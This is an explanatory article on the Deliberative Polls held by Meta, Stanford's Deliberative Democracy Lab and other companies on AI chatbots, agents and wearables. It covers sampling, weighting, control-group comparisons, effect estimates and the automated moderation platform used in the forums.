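# Deliberative forums with nationally representative samples on AI chatbots and AI agents: how they work and what they have produced

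## What a deliberative forum on AI is and who has held them

A deliberative forum on AI is an event where members of the public study how AI systems should behave, discuss it with one another and with experts, and then record their opinions. One forum, held over a weekend in October 2023, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They considered, for example, whether an AI chatbot should use a person's past conversations to improve its service, and whether the company should have to tell the user. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve questions from that weekend, including which sources a chatbot should draw on and whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with one.

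Meta sponsored the event, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab supplied the method. Meta has since held forums with the lab on AI agents and on AI glasses, and in 2025 five other companies joined it for a forum on agents. All of these events were Deliberative Polls, a type of survey.

### The Deliberative Poll

A Deliberative Poll surveys the same representative sample before and after its members learn about and discuss an issue. James Fishkin, the political scientist who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, came up with the idea in 1988. The lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the procedure. Organisers poll a random, representative sample, then invite its members to a weekend of discussion and send them a balanced briefing document, which they also publish. Participants discuss the issue in small groups and work out questions to put to experts and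 politicians who disagree with one another. At the end, they answer the original survey again. The classic version brought people together in one place with trained moderators, while the forums on AI take place by video and use software to moderate.

Participants rate "proposals", which are short policy statements, from 0 (oppose) to 10 (support). Democracy Technologies, an online publication that sent an observer to the 2023 forum, quotes a proposal that informed users should be able to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. The discussion groups are formed at random, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study that uses four of the lab's American polls as a benchmark for how language models influence opinion.

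Fishkin's case against ordinary polls starts from what social scientists call rational ignorance. One citizen has almost no influence on a policy, so most people sensibly spend their time on something other than studying it. Pollsters get answers from them anyway, and the lab describes what such polls pick up as "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines". The worry is greater with a new product, because people can answer questions about AI agents without ever having used one. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, Nick Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, similarly contrasted deliberative forums with the usual user surveys, which collect impressions from people who may not know the subject.

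An open consultation, where anyone may send in comments, has a different weakness, which is that nobody knows how closely the people who respond resemble the rest of the public. They have often thought hard about the matter, but they are also the people who have the time to write or a grievance to air.

The lab holds that changes between the two surveys represent the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation methods, more cautiously calls the results "hypothetical representations" of public opinion. The caution seems right, because the whole public never deliberates this way and so nobody can check the estimate directly. The estimate depends on how closely the sample resembles the population and on evidence that the discussions changed opinion. To provide that evidence, a control group answers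 both surveys without deliberating. A product team that wants to predict how customers will react next month would probably learn more from an ordinary poll, because those customers will not have read the briefing.

Chang and colleagues point out that participants who keep their view after hearing the counterarguments have also reached a considered judgment, so the level of support in the second survey deserves as much attention as the change from the first.

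Fishkin owns the trademark on the name, and the fees support research at the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab says he has directed or advised every Deliberative Poll so far, more than 150 in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. His involvement has presumably kept the method uniform, but it also means that the people who vouch for the method are largely those who run it.

A citizens' assembly also has a random sample, expert briefings and small groups, but its members write or approve recommendations together. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their county government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice from the think tank New America for a discussion of the assembly in November 2026. Participants in a Deliberative Poll don't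 have to agree. Each person fills in a confidential survey, and researchers add up the answers. Fishkin counts the confidential survey among the best conditions for deliberation, according to the podcast Real Democracy Now.

Private answers weaken the pressure to go along with the group and show how many people hold a minority view. But participants cannot use the survey to amend a proposal or add one that the organisers left out, so whoever writes the proposals has a good deal of power over the result.

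### Chatbots and agents

An AI chatbot is a program that answers a user in conversation, as ChatGPT does. An AI agent also takes actions for the user, such as booking a table or paying a bill. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) defines an agent as a type of AI that responds to prompts "by performing actions for you, or on your behalf".

The forums have drawn the line between chatbots and agents loosely. The 2024 forum was nominally about agents, but participants spent much of it on consent, transparency and human-like behaviour, which also matter for chatbots. Meta (2024) had announced it as a forum on "AI agents and chatbots". For the 2025 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* defines agents more strictly, as systems that "reason, plan, and act on behalf of users". Participants in the two years may therefore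 have pictured different things when asked about "agents", which would make their answers harder to compare.

### The forums since 2022

Meta publishes a list of the consultations it sponsors, which it calls Community Forums. The dates, countries and sample sizes in the table come from that list as of June 2026, and the details of the metaverse forum come from Meta's separate page on it.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants | Guiding question | Companies behind it | Organisers |
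|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation (pilot) | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 | What should Meta do about climate posts that mislead but contain no claim fact-checkers can debunk? | Meta | Behavioural Insights Team, with Meta |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 32 countries | 6,488 | How far are platform owners responsible for protecting people? | Meta | Behavioural Insights Team and Stanford |
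| October 2023 | AI chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users? | Meta | Stanford and Behavioural Insights Team |
| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How should agents provide proactive, personalised experiences, and how should agents and users interact? | Meta | Stanford |
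| November 2025 | AI agents (Industry-Wide Forum) | India, United States | 503 | How should people use agents, and where do they see the most value in them? | Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash, Microsoft | Stanford |
| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | India, United States | 550 | How will expectations of privacy change as wearables spread, and who should decide the rules? | Meta | Stanford |

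Meta started with subjects other than AI. For the climate pilot, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that applies behavioural science to public policy, held three online assemblies with Facebook users. Participants voted on four fixed options, ranging from informing users about misleading posts to taking no action, and suggested how Meta might carry out the policies. One American participant said afterwards that the purpose "was to come to a consensus at the end", so the pilot was closer to a citizens' assembly than to a Deliberative Poll.

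The metaverse forum, on conduct in virtual reality, was the first Deliberative Poll of the series and a very large one. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®*, 14 survey organisations recruited people who deliberated in 23 languages on 56 proposals. The forum was new in that a technology company, Meta, asked users in dozens of countries about its own rules. Democracy Technologies calls it the first time a private company had initiated a Deliberative Poll to collect opinions about its products, although electric utilities in Texas held Deliberative Polls with their customers in the 1990s.

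Meta labels each of these figures "Representative Sample", but the samples represent different populations. 9to5Mac reported that the organisers of the climate pilot wanted people who broadly resembled Facebook's users. The metaverse sample represented social media users around the world, with China as the main exception. The organisers did not seek samples that matched each country's general population until 2023.

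They also recruited each country's sample separately, so Chang and colleagues ask readers to treat the 2023 forum as four independent deliberations. Each country's 2023 results are based on between 336 and 414 people, so the total of 1,545 is a poor guide to how precise those results are. The 2024 results are based on an average of about 177 people per country.

Some participant counts differ between sources. For the metaverse forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives "more than 6,300" and Meta gives 6,488. For the forum on AI glasses, both Meta and the lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* give 550, with 300 from the United States and 250 from India. But the lab counts 319 participants in its full report on the American forum (2026) and 261 in its companion report on India (2026), for a total of 580.

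The numbering of the forums is more likely to mislead, so the year is a safer label. Chang and colleagues call the 2023 chatbot forum the "second" Meta Community Forum, while Democracy Technologies calls it the third. The difference is whether the count includes the climate pilot, which Broxmeyer, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, distinguishes from the "first full Community Forum" on the metaverse. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's press release on the 2024 forum, *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, uses "second" in its title because it was the second forum on generative AI, and "third" in its text because it was the third Meta forum.

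The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* named four companies taking part in the Industry-Wide Forum: Cohere, which builds language models for businesses; Meta; the software company Oracle; and the payments company PayPal. Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash joined before the event, according to the lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public input on AI, advised the companies. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026 with more companies. The lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* includes a Deliberative Poll it held in Taiwan on using AI to protect the integrity of information, which was not part of the company series.

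### Who pays, who chooses and who receives the results

Meta sponsors its own forums. When it launched the series, its vice-president for governance, Brent Harris (2022), wrote in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* that the Behavioural Insights Team would host the metaverse event "on our behalf". It is less clear who funded the Industry-Wide Forum. Stanford convened it, and in its announcements the lab presented the six firms as collaborators but didn't mention who paid.

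Meta also chose the four countries for 2023, which Chang and colleagues describe as having many Meta users. Meta gave a different reason for its 2024 choice, saying it wanted people from regions historically underrepresented in discussions of innovation.

Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics of the 2023 forum together with the Stanford lab. Meta says it looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad. It considers a topic broad if the possible solutions affect a whole area of governance, not just a single product. Under that rule, participants may discuss whether chatbots should remember conversations, but probably not whether Meta should release a particular chatbot. The forum on AI glasses came close to breaking the rule, because Meta sells them.

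Canning Malkin, a researcher who has worked on agenda-setting in citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that governments limit deliberation before anyone has selected the experts and participants. Her point applies at least as strongly to companies, because the public cannot vote out their managers.

Stanford directs the events. The Behavioural Insights Team worked on the 2022 and 2023 forums, but Meta and the lab do not name it as a partner in the later ones. Meta says it develops the briefing materials with the lab and other outside experts, and an advisory committee then vets them. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the committee included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (an American advocacy group), and academics from two Indian institutions. Some committee members also sat on the expert panels.

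The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has closer ties to Meta than a pollster has to a client. In its release on the 2024 forum, the lab reported that AI specialists from Meta had begun research with it on how AI might scale up deliberation, and that Meta was supporting a group of independent researchers who would evaluate the forum data. These ties are not evidence that the lab has tilted a result, but they make the published figures important. The lab's reports include the ratings from before and after deliberation, which outsiders can examine.

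After a forum, Meta receives the survey results and the main themes of the small-group discussions, and the lab publishes the final report. According to Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, the company's wearables teams are also briefed on this material. The teams are not obliged to act on it. Harris called the metaverse forum's recommendations "non-binding" from the start, though he promised a public response. Meta made no prior agreement about follow-up for the 2023 forum, whereas governments that hold such events often agree at least to consider what participants recommend. The observer from Democracy Technologies noticed that some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them and what would happen to their answers.

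## How participants are recruited and what the control group shows

The organisers of the 2023 chatbot forum recruited from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up with a polling firm to answer surveys. These people were not drawn at random from the population. A Deliberative Poll is supposed to start from a random sample, and Democracy Technologies described the method that way when it covered the forum. Recruitment narrowed the pool further, since participants had to want to spend a weekend talking about chatbots and had to turn up.

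The organisers claim that the participants' opinions represent those of their country, and that the forum caused the changes in the participants' opinions. The control group is somewhat stronger evidence that the forum caused the changes than the sample is that the opinions are representative.

### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

Participants were recruited by YouGov, the polling firm Stanford's lab has used for Deliberative Polls since the late 2000s. According to Chang and colleagues, YouGov interviewed about 4,000 adults in each country for a baseline survey. It asked them whether they would like to join a series of online discussions and whether it could pass their email addresses to Stanford. About a third were interested. The organisers invited some of these people and kept the rest as a control group. After the discussions on 28 and 29 October 2023, they sent a second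 survey to the control group and to the invitees who had attended.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to deliberate | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Share of invitees who took part | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
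| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Controls who finished | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |
| Share of controls who finished | 76.7% | 81.1% | 77.7% | 61.2% | 73.8% |

The lab had wanted 200 participants per country and got nearly twice as many. Even so, fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed ended up in the discussions. (Some counts differ slightly within the report. The analysis of opinions uses 244 American controls, for example, where the recruitment table has 238. The differences are too small to matter.)

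Chang and colleagues write that respondents "were assigned" to the two groups but do not say how. The organisers invited 69% of the interested Brazilians and 78% of the interested Germans, but these figures don't show whether assignment was random, because a lottery can have unequal odds. Anyone who treats the forum as a randomised experiment therefore has to assume that it was. Drawing the control group from interested people was a good decision either way, because it avoids comparing volunteers with people who never wanted to attend.

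Even a perfect lottery would not have kept the two groups comparable, because about 39% of the invitees took part, while 74% of the controls finished. Completing a second questionnaire takes much less effort than a weekend of video calls, so the control group kept many members who would have dropped out if the organisers had invited them. The remaining participants were probably keener on the subject than the remaining controls, or freer at weekends, or more at ease on camera.

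Medical trials deal with this problem by comparing everyone who was offered the drug, including those who never took it, with everyone who wasn't. That comparison is impossible for the 2023 forum because the organisers sent no second survey to the 2,429 invitees who stayed away.

### What weighting does

YouGov weighted the participants, counting some more and others less, to make the group resemble the population. It weighted the control group separately. The procedure, called raking, adjusts the weights to match one set of population figures at a time and repeats the adjustments until the sample matches every set.

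In a hypothetical forum of 100 participants, 60 are under 50 and 60 have a degree. Nationally, half of adults are under 50 and 40% have a degree.

The weighting starts with age. Each person under 50 counts as 50/60, or 0.83 of a person, and each older person as 50/40, or 1.25. The ages now match the country, but graduates still make up 58% of the total. The next step multiplies graduates' weights by 40/58.3 and everyone else's by 60/41.7. Education now matches, but the under-50s have fallen to 47%. Repeating both adjustments a few times makes age and education match together.

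| Group | People in the sample | After adjusting for age | After adjusting for education | Final count | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 40 | 33.3 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 0.60 |
| Under 50, no degree | 20 | 16.7 | 24.0 | 25.9 | 1.29 |
| 50 and over, degree | 20 | 25.0 | 17.1 | 15.9 | 0.79 |
| 50 and over, no degree | 20 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 1.71 |

After raking, each of the twenty older participants without a degree counts as 1.71 people. Suppose these twenty joined because they love gadgets, unlike most people of their age and schooling. Raking doesn't change their opinions, but it gives them as much influence on the result as about 34 people.

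For the real forum, YouGov raked the weights on the combination of age and gender, and on education. In the United States it also took account of race and region, and built its target from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large government survey. In Germany the organisers had no data on education after secondary school, so the weights there could not distinguish university graduates from people with the same school certificate who never went to university.

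Weighting can also make results depend heavily on a few people. In one of Chang and colleagues' tables, 7.7% of the Brazilian participants, or 26 people, had primary education or less. In a second table, the share is 21.7%. The lower figure is probably unweighted and the higher one weighted. If so, each of the 26 counts as almost three people on average. The second table gives 13.2% for the Brazilian control group, which is odd because YouGov says it weighted both groups on education, and groups weighted to the same target should have matching shares.

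### Do the results generalise?

Chang and colleagues argue that because their results are weighted, "the results are generalizable" to the population of each country. That inference is too strong, because weighting corrects only for the traits used in the weights. The opinions generalise only if people who join a survey panel, volunteer for a weekend of discussion and then show up think like other people of the same age, gender and education.

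The sample may have included too many chatbot users. About 60% of participants said before the event that they had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, which looks high for a cross-section of adults in any of the four countries in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. YouGov did not weight the sample by chatbot use. Chang and colleagues found that non-users were generally more cautious. The difference was particularly large in the United States, where users were 20 to 30 percentage points more favourable than non-users to letting people use chatbots however they like. If the sample did have too many users, it probably overstates support for the permissive proposals. The discussions narrowed the gap between users and non-users, which would reduce the error but not remove it.

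The organisers could probably test this with data they already have. YouGov gave a baseline survey to all 16,344 people, including the nearly 11,000 who weren't interested in taking part. If that survey included the proposals, or even just the question on chatbot use, the lab could compare the eventual participants with everyone else. The published comparison covers only participants and controls, all of whom had volunteered.

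The panel accounts for only part of this. People in a truly random sample would also have had to give up a weekend, and those who agreed would still have differed from those who refused. The panel adds another layer of self-selection. It also removes the usual basis for a margin of error, since nobody knows what chance any particular adult had of being on the panel.

Changes in opinion may also generalise better than levels of opinion. A sample that is more fond of technology than the public will give the wrong level of support for a permissive proposal, but it might react to a good counterargument much as everyone else does. Nobody has shown this for the AI forums, but it is a reasonable hope, and a reason to trust the direction of a shift more than a claim that, say, 57% of Germans hold some view.

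CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes participants in the 2024 forum on agents as representative samples of the general population of five countries. But in its method section, the sample is described only as representative "with respect to gender", with participants who "varied" in age, education and whether they lived in a city.

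Drop-out was again large in what appears to be the Indian part of that forum. Serban's abstract, *Deliberating AI in India*, reports that 1,068 people took the baseline survey, 570 were in the participant and control groups combined, and 271 completed the survey after deliberation.

### The Indian sample for the forum on AI glasses

Of the samples described as representative, the Indian one from November 2025 fits that description least well. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab calls the 261 participants representative of India's general population, but it reports that 61.8% were men, so about 38% were women. (An appendix gives 61.8% as the share of women, presumably by mistake.) Women made up 48.5% of the population in 2011, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Women and Men in India 2024*, which summarises an official report. India's statistics ministry, MoSPI, projects little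 change in the ratio, from 943 women per 1,000 men in 2011 to 952 in 2036.

The participants were less representative in education. About 45% were graduates, and 90% had at least passed high school. Nationally, 67.8% of people aged 15 and over have at least secondary education, according to Vision IAS's *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (2026), an exam-coaching company's summary of the government's labour survey. People without secondary education therefore make up about a third of that age group but a tenth of the forum.

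The participants were also mostly young and urban. About 62% were under 35, and only 4.9% (about 13 people) were 55 or older. City dwellers made up 63% and rural residents 17.6%, although most Indians live in villages. Everyone deliberated in Hindi, which excluded the many Indians, particularly in the south, who do not speak it well enough to debate.

These imbalances could affect the results, because participants rated, among other things, whether AI glasses would help them at work. The National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey Annual Report, 2025* (2026) reports that 79.1% of Indian men aged 15 and over are in the labour force, compared with 40.0% of women. A sample with too many men therefore probably has too many workers, and with so many graduates it probably has too many office workers.

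Weighting does not seem to have corrected this, because the lab's percentages appear to be weighted already. The share of illiterate participants is 0.5%, and no whole number of people out of 261 comes to 0.5%. The participants and the controls also have exactly the same gender split, as they would if someone had weighted both groups to the same target. If so, the target was something other than India's adult population, possibly the population that an online panel can reach.

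The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's best defence is that the Indian ratings did not differ significantly by gender, age, or urban or rural residence, and differed by education on only one proposal. This is fairly persuasive for gender, because having too many men does not bias a proposal's average rating if men and women rate it alike. It is much less persuasive for age, because the comparison included only 13 people over 54, too few to detect any but very large differences. It also cannot show what villagers who did not take part think, since those who join an online panel and spend a weekend on video calls may have more in common with city people than with their neighbours.

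The American sample for the same forum doesn't have this problem. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 50.9% of participants were female, 22.8% were 65 or older, and about a third had at least a four-year degree. So the problem is less the method than its use with an online panel in a country where many people are hard to reach online. The lab also describes the Indian sample in the Industry-Wide Forum, held the same month, as nationally representative, but its announcement doesn't include a breakdown that readers could check.

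The Indian results on glasses are best read as the views of young, educated, mostly urban Hindi speakers. A company that sells glasses might well want their views, since they are likely to be among the first buyers, but a government would need other data to learn what Indians as a whole think.

### Comparing participants with the control group

The organisers rely heavily on the control group to defend their samples. Chang and colleagues found it similar to the participants in gender, age and education. They then compared how each group had rated the proposals before the event, and called this a check on "attitudinal representativeness".

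The name is misleading because both groups came from the same panel and had said they were interested. If the panel had too many technology enthusiasts, both groups would too, and they would still pass the check easily. A match between participants and controls is good evidence that the control group is a fair comparison, but hardly any evidence that either group resembles the country.

The groups were similar enough for a fair comparison in three countries. Out of 36 items, they differed significantly on three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. A difference is significant here if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, so about two of the 36 would be expected by chance. In Germany, the groups differed significantly on 13.

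Chang and colleagues reply that the German gaps were small and that both groups were on the same side of each question. The largest gap was 1.1 points on the 0 to 10 scale, on whether informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romantic relationships. The controls averaged 4.83 and the participants 3.77. Although small relative to the scale, that gap is larger than any effect Chang and colleagues attribute to the forum in Germany, which is a serious problem when the purpose is to measure changes of half a point.

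The later forums have also had control groups. In 2024 there were more controls (1,033) than participants. For the Indian forum on glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that the controls had somewhat less education than the participants, but no significant gap in opinion before the forum. In the United States, it found gaps on two proposals, both about letting the AI assistant decide how people may use the glasses. The controls were about 0.8 points more favourable, though both groups were opposed. Neither report compares how much the two groups changed, so their before-and-after figures are for participants alone.

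### One effect worked through

That comparison, called a difference in differences, is the participants' change in opinion minus the control group's change over the same period.

One proposal in 2023, for example, was that AI chatbots should use past conversations to improve the service even if the user is not informed. American participants rated it 5.11 before the forum and 4.15 after, a fall of 0.96. American controls, who did no reading or discussion, also lowered their rating, from 5.14 to 4.77, a fall of 0.37.

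(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

So about 0.6 points of the fall is attributable to the forum. More than a third of the change would apparently have happened anyway.

People can change their minds without deliberating. They may have seen something in the news, or answering three dozen questions about chatbots might have set them thinking and left them with firmer views by the second survey. The control group captures such effects, whatever their cause. Chang and colleagues, in their report on the 2024 forum, say that the control group's main purpose is "to demonstrate" that changes after deliberation result from the event, but in this case it showed that a good part of the change had other causes.

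The calculation assumes that the participants would have changed as much as the controls did if they had stayed at home. For this proposal the assumption is fairly easy to accept, because the two American groups started only 0.02 points apart. But nobody can rule out that people keen enough to give up a weekend were already thinking harder about privacy and would have changed more than the controls without attending.

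The same calculation for the other countries gives −1.15 in Brazil, −0.49 in Spain and −0.46 in Germany, though the German result is not statistically significant. Four separately recruited samples moved in the same direction by around half a point or more, which makes this the finding in the 2023 data most likely to be a real effect of the forum.

### The totals by country

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
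|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items on which the groups already differed | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Significant effects of the forum | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Largest effect | −1.15 | +1.01 | +0.99 | −0.60 |
| Item with the largest effect | Using past conversations without informing the user | Relying mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | Using past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | Using past conversations without informing the user |

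Chang and colleagues report 30 significant effects from 144 tests, 36 in each of four countries. Chance alone would have produced about seven, so the forum did change some opinions. But perhaps a quarter of the 30 are flukes, and the table doesn't show which. It is safer to rely on the ten effects that are significant at the stricter 1% level, where chance would produce one or two. Five of those ten effects are from Spain.

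Even these counts are probably too high. Chang and colleagues describe their significance tests as t-tests, which assume that each person's answers are independent. But participants spent the weekend in small groups trying to persuade one another. If one forceful speaker changes nine listeners' minds, those changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine, so an ordinary t-test overstates how certain the result is.

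The United States had four effects, only slightly more than the two expected by chance. Participants' ratings there changed significantly on 16 of the 36 items, but most of those changes were not clearly different from those in the control group. Across the four countries, the controls had 13 significant changes without attending a forum.

The German effects need the most caution. Five of the eight are on items where the groups already differed before the forum, and in all five the gap had shrunk by the second survey. Regression to the mean would be expected to produce this pattern. A group's unusually low average in one survey is usually partly due to chance, so its next average tends to be closer to normal even if nothing has happened in between.

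One of the five is about letting people use a chatbot to help with their human relationships without telling the other person. The German participants' rating fell slightly, from 3.16 to 3.04, while the controls' rating fell from 3.88 to 3.31. Subtracting one change from the other gives a "significant" effect of +0.45, as though the forum had made participants more favourable to secret assistance, even though their own rating fell. The simpler explanation is that the controls started unusually high and came back down, though the forum may have protected participants from a nationwide fall in support. The largest German effect, on national sources, has the same weakness, since more than half of the 1.01 points comes from a fall among the controls.

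Brazilian participants also started 0.67 points below the controls on using past conversations without informing the user, but they then moved further away. Regression to the mean would have moved them back up, so it cannot explain the change.

### Opinions that did not change

On most items the forum had no significant effect. American participants, for example, rated limiting chatbots to friendly companionship and excluding romance at 7.50 before the forum and 7.55 after it. A view that participants keep after hearing the counterarguments is still a considered judgment, and a company can expect people not to drop it as soon as someone explains the other side.

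Opinions can shift considerably even when the average barely changes, though. The American average on using past conversations when the user has been informed went only from 6.87 to 6.96, but the share in favour rose from 67.2% to 74.5%. The share who answered "don't know" fell from 8.3% to 3.1%, so some people evidently formed an opinion over the weekend.

The lack of a significant effect also doesn't prove that the forum had none. With a few hundred people in each group, effects smaller than about half a point often went undetected, as happened with the German result on past conversations.

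The control group is also less useful when opinions did not change. It can show that the forum caused a change, but without one, the only result to report is the level of support. Whether that level holds for the country depends entirely on the sample, which is the weakest part of the design. Findings about steady opinions therefore depend on the sample more than findings about change do, although they sound the safest.

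### Which part of the forum changed people's minds?

Participants could read the briefing materials, talk in small groups and listen to experts, while the control group did none of this. A difference between the two groups therefore measures the effect of the whole weekend, and comparing them can't show how much of that effect came from the reading, the discussion or the experts.

Between the two surveys, the share of participants who had ever used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign of curiosity, which it may be, but some people's views could also have changed because they had tried a chatbot. In 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab added a chatbot that answered questions about the briefing materials. The lab reports that 85.2% of the Indian participants and 56.5% of the Americans used it.

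The argument for a Deliberative Poll is that people need to talk to one another and question experts before their opinions are worth much. If reading the briefing accounted for most of the change, a company could skip the weekend, send the document to a much larger sample, and get nearly the same answers for much less money. To find out, the organisers would need a third group that gets the briefing materials and answers both surveys but never joins a discussion.

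## Small groups, the automated moderator and expert panels

Participants in the 2023 chatbot forum had 38 proposals to consider in one weekend. They received a briefing document, vetted by the advisory committee, with arguments for and against the proposals. During the event, they watched videos of the same material. For the 2025 forum on AI glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used a briefing that also explained what frontier AI (the most advanced models) and AI wearables are, along with their uses and limitations.

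The briefing keeps influencing participants during the discussion, because its arguments stay on the screen throughout and the software quotes some of them to people who have gone quiet. The chatbot that the lab added in 2025 drew only on the briefing and would not answer questions about anything else. This kept out the mistakes and biases of a general-purpose chatbot, but participants could not use it to find out what the briefing had left out.

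### Inside a discussion room

Participants join from a web browser, and the software assigns them to video rooms at random as they arrive, though latecomers tend to end up together, so the mix isn't perfectly random. Rooms in Meta's forums have held about eight to ten people on average, with no human moderator. Siu told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that she dreams of hundreds of thousands of groups deliberating at once, which would require more human moderators than anyone could train.

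In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe the platform they built to moderate small-group discussions. More than 30,000 people have used it since 2018. A participant who wants to talk clicks a button and joins a queue that everyone can see. Each speaker gets 45 seconds, and then the next person's microphone comes on. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, and people mostly do so to report a sound problem or ask for a clarification. The designers tried a weighted queue that divided speaking time slightly more evenly, but they dropped it because participants preferred a queue they could follow.

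If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software sends everyone a prompt, or "nudge". It also nudges individuals who have been silent for a set time, usually three minutes. Some nudges address the person by name. Others quote the briefing argument that the group has discussed least and ask what the person thinks of it.

The software also divides the available time among the topics. Any participant can propose moving on, and the group does so if at least two people, and more than half of those who respond, vote in favour. A group that runs 20% over its time on a topic has to move on regardless.

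People do most of the intervening when participants are uncivil, although the lab's reports credit the platform. The software scans the live transcript for abusive language, and participants can report one another. The software then prompts the other participants for their view and alerts a human supervisor, who can message the offender, switch off their microphone or remove them. Supervisors can also watch any room unseen.

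The automated moderator relies mostly on timers and vote counts, which don't need AI. It uses AI to transcribe the discussion, estimate how abusive a remark is and track which arguments the group has covered.

The moderator does not give opinions, summarise the discussion, press for agreement or correct false statements. The designers took these limits from Stanford's guidelines for human moderators. The limits protect the discussion from a biased moderator, but they are riskier when many participants hardly know the technology, because a false claim about what chatbots do with personal data can go uncorrected until another participant or an expert challenges it.

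The designers also wanted participants to talk to one another rather than to a moderator with a personality. But Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* reports that a nurse at a different forum on the platform assumed the automated voice belonged to Siu.

Small groups have little time for each proposal. The 2023 forum scheduled 3.8 hours of small-group discussion over four sessions, or about 57 minutes a session. Choosing questions for the experts typically takes 15 minutes and the recorded instructions take about five, which leaves around 37 minutes per session. A group that covered all 38 proposals over the four sessions would have roughly four minutes for each, while ten people taking one full turn each would need seven and a half minutes.

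Many participants also missed sessions or left early. Dividing the hours that Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong list by the number of participants gives an average of about two hours per participant in 2023 and 2024, and 1.7 hours in each of the two forums in November 2025. People therefore spent less time talking and listening to one another than "a weekend of deliberation" suggests.

### Questions for the experts

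At the end of a session, each participant can submit one question for the experts. Participants rank the questions, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person ranks it. Starting with the top question, participants suggest improvements and the question's author edits the wording. The group then votes for one question to send, and votes for a second one separately so that it can avoid sending two that overlap.

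Twenty rooms would produce forty questions, which is more than a panel has time to answer. The organisers can use software to group similar questions, then select one from each group or have AI write one that represents the whole group. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check how well such a shortlist represents the interests of all participants. Some of the researchers work for Meta's AI research laboratory. It would be better if someone not employed by a sponsor also ran the check, although the researchers' involvement doesn't give Meta control over the questions at any forum.

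In the plenary session, experts who disagree answer the chosen questions. This is participants' main chance to raise something the briefing omitted, though many of the experts come from the committee that vetted the briefing. After the last plenary, participants fill in the final survey.

### Comparing software with human moderators

Finnish researchers and colleagues from Stanford ran the strongest test of the automated moderator. *Good deliberation regardless of mode* (Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues) reports on a Deliberative Poll on drug policy and fuel taxes, with 671 participants drawn from a random sample of 30,000 Finns. The researchers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform with the automated one. Groups had around ten members in all three formats, and everyone received briefing materials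 and could question experts.

The choice of moderator made little difference. *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, by Backström, Grönlund and colleagues, reports similar learning, opinion change and decline in polarisation in all three versions. Support for legalising cannabis rose and support for cutting fuel tax fell in each, according to Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, an article for Sitra, a Finnish public fund that helped to organise the event. One of the researchers told Sitra that the automated version was considerably cheaper.

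This is good evidence because participants were assigned to the software at random and did not choose it themselves. But each version had only a little over 200 people, so the researchers could have missed moderate differences. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong add that an experiment in Nepal, using an audio-only version of the platform, mostly confirmed the Finnish results under harder technical conditions.

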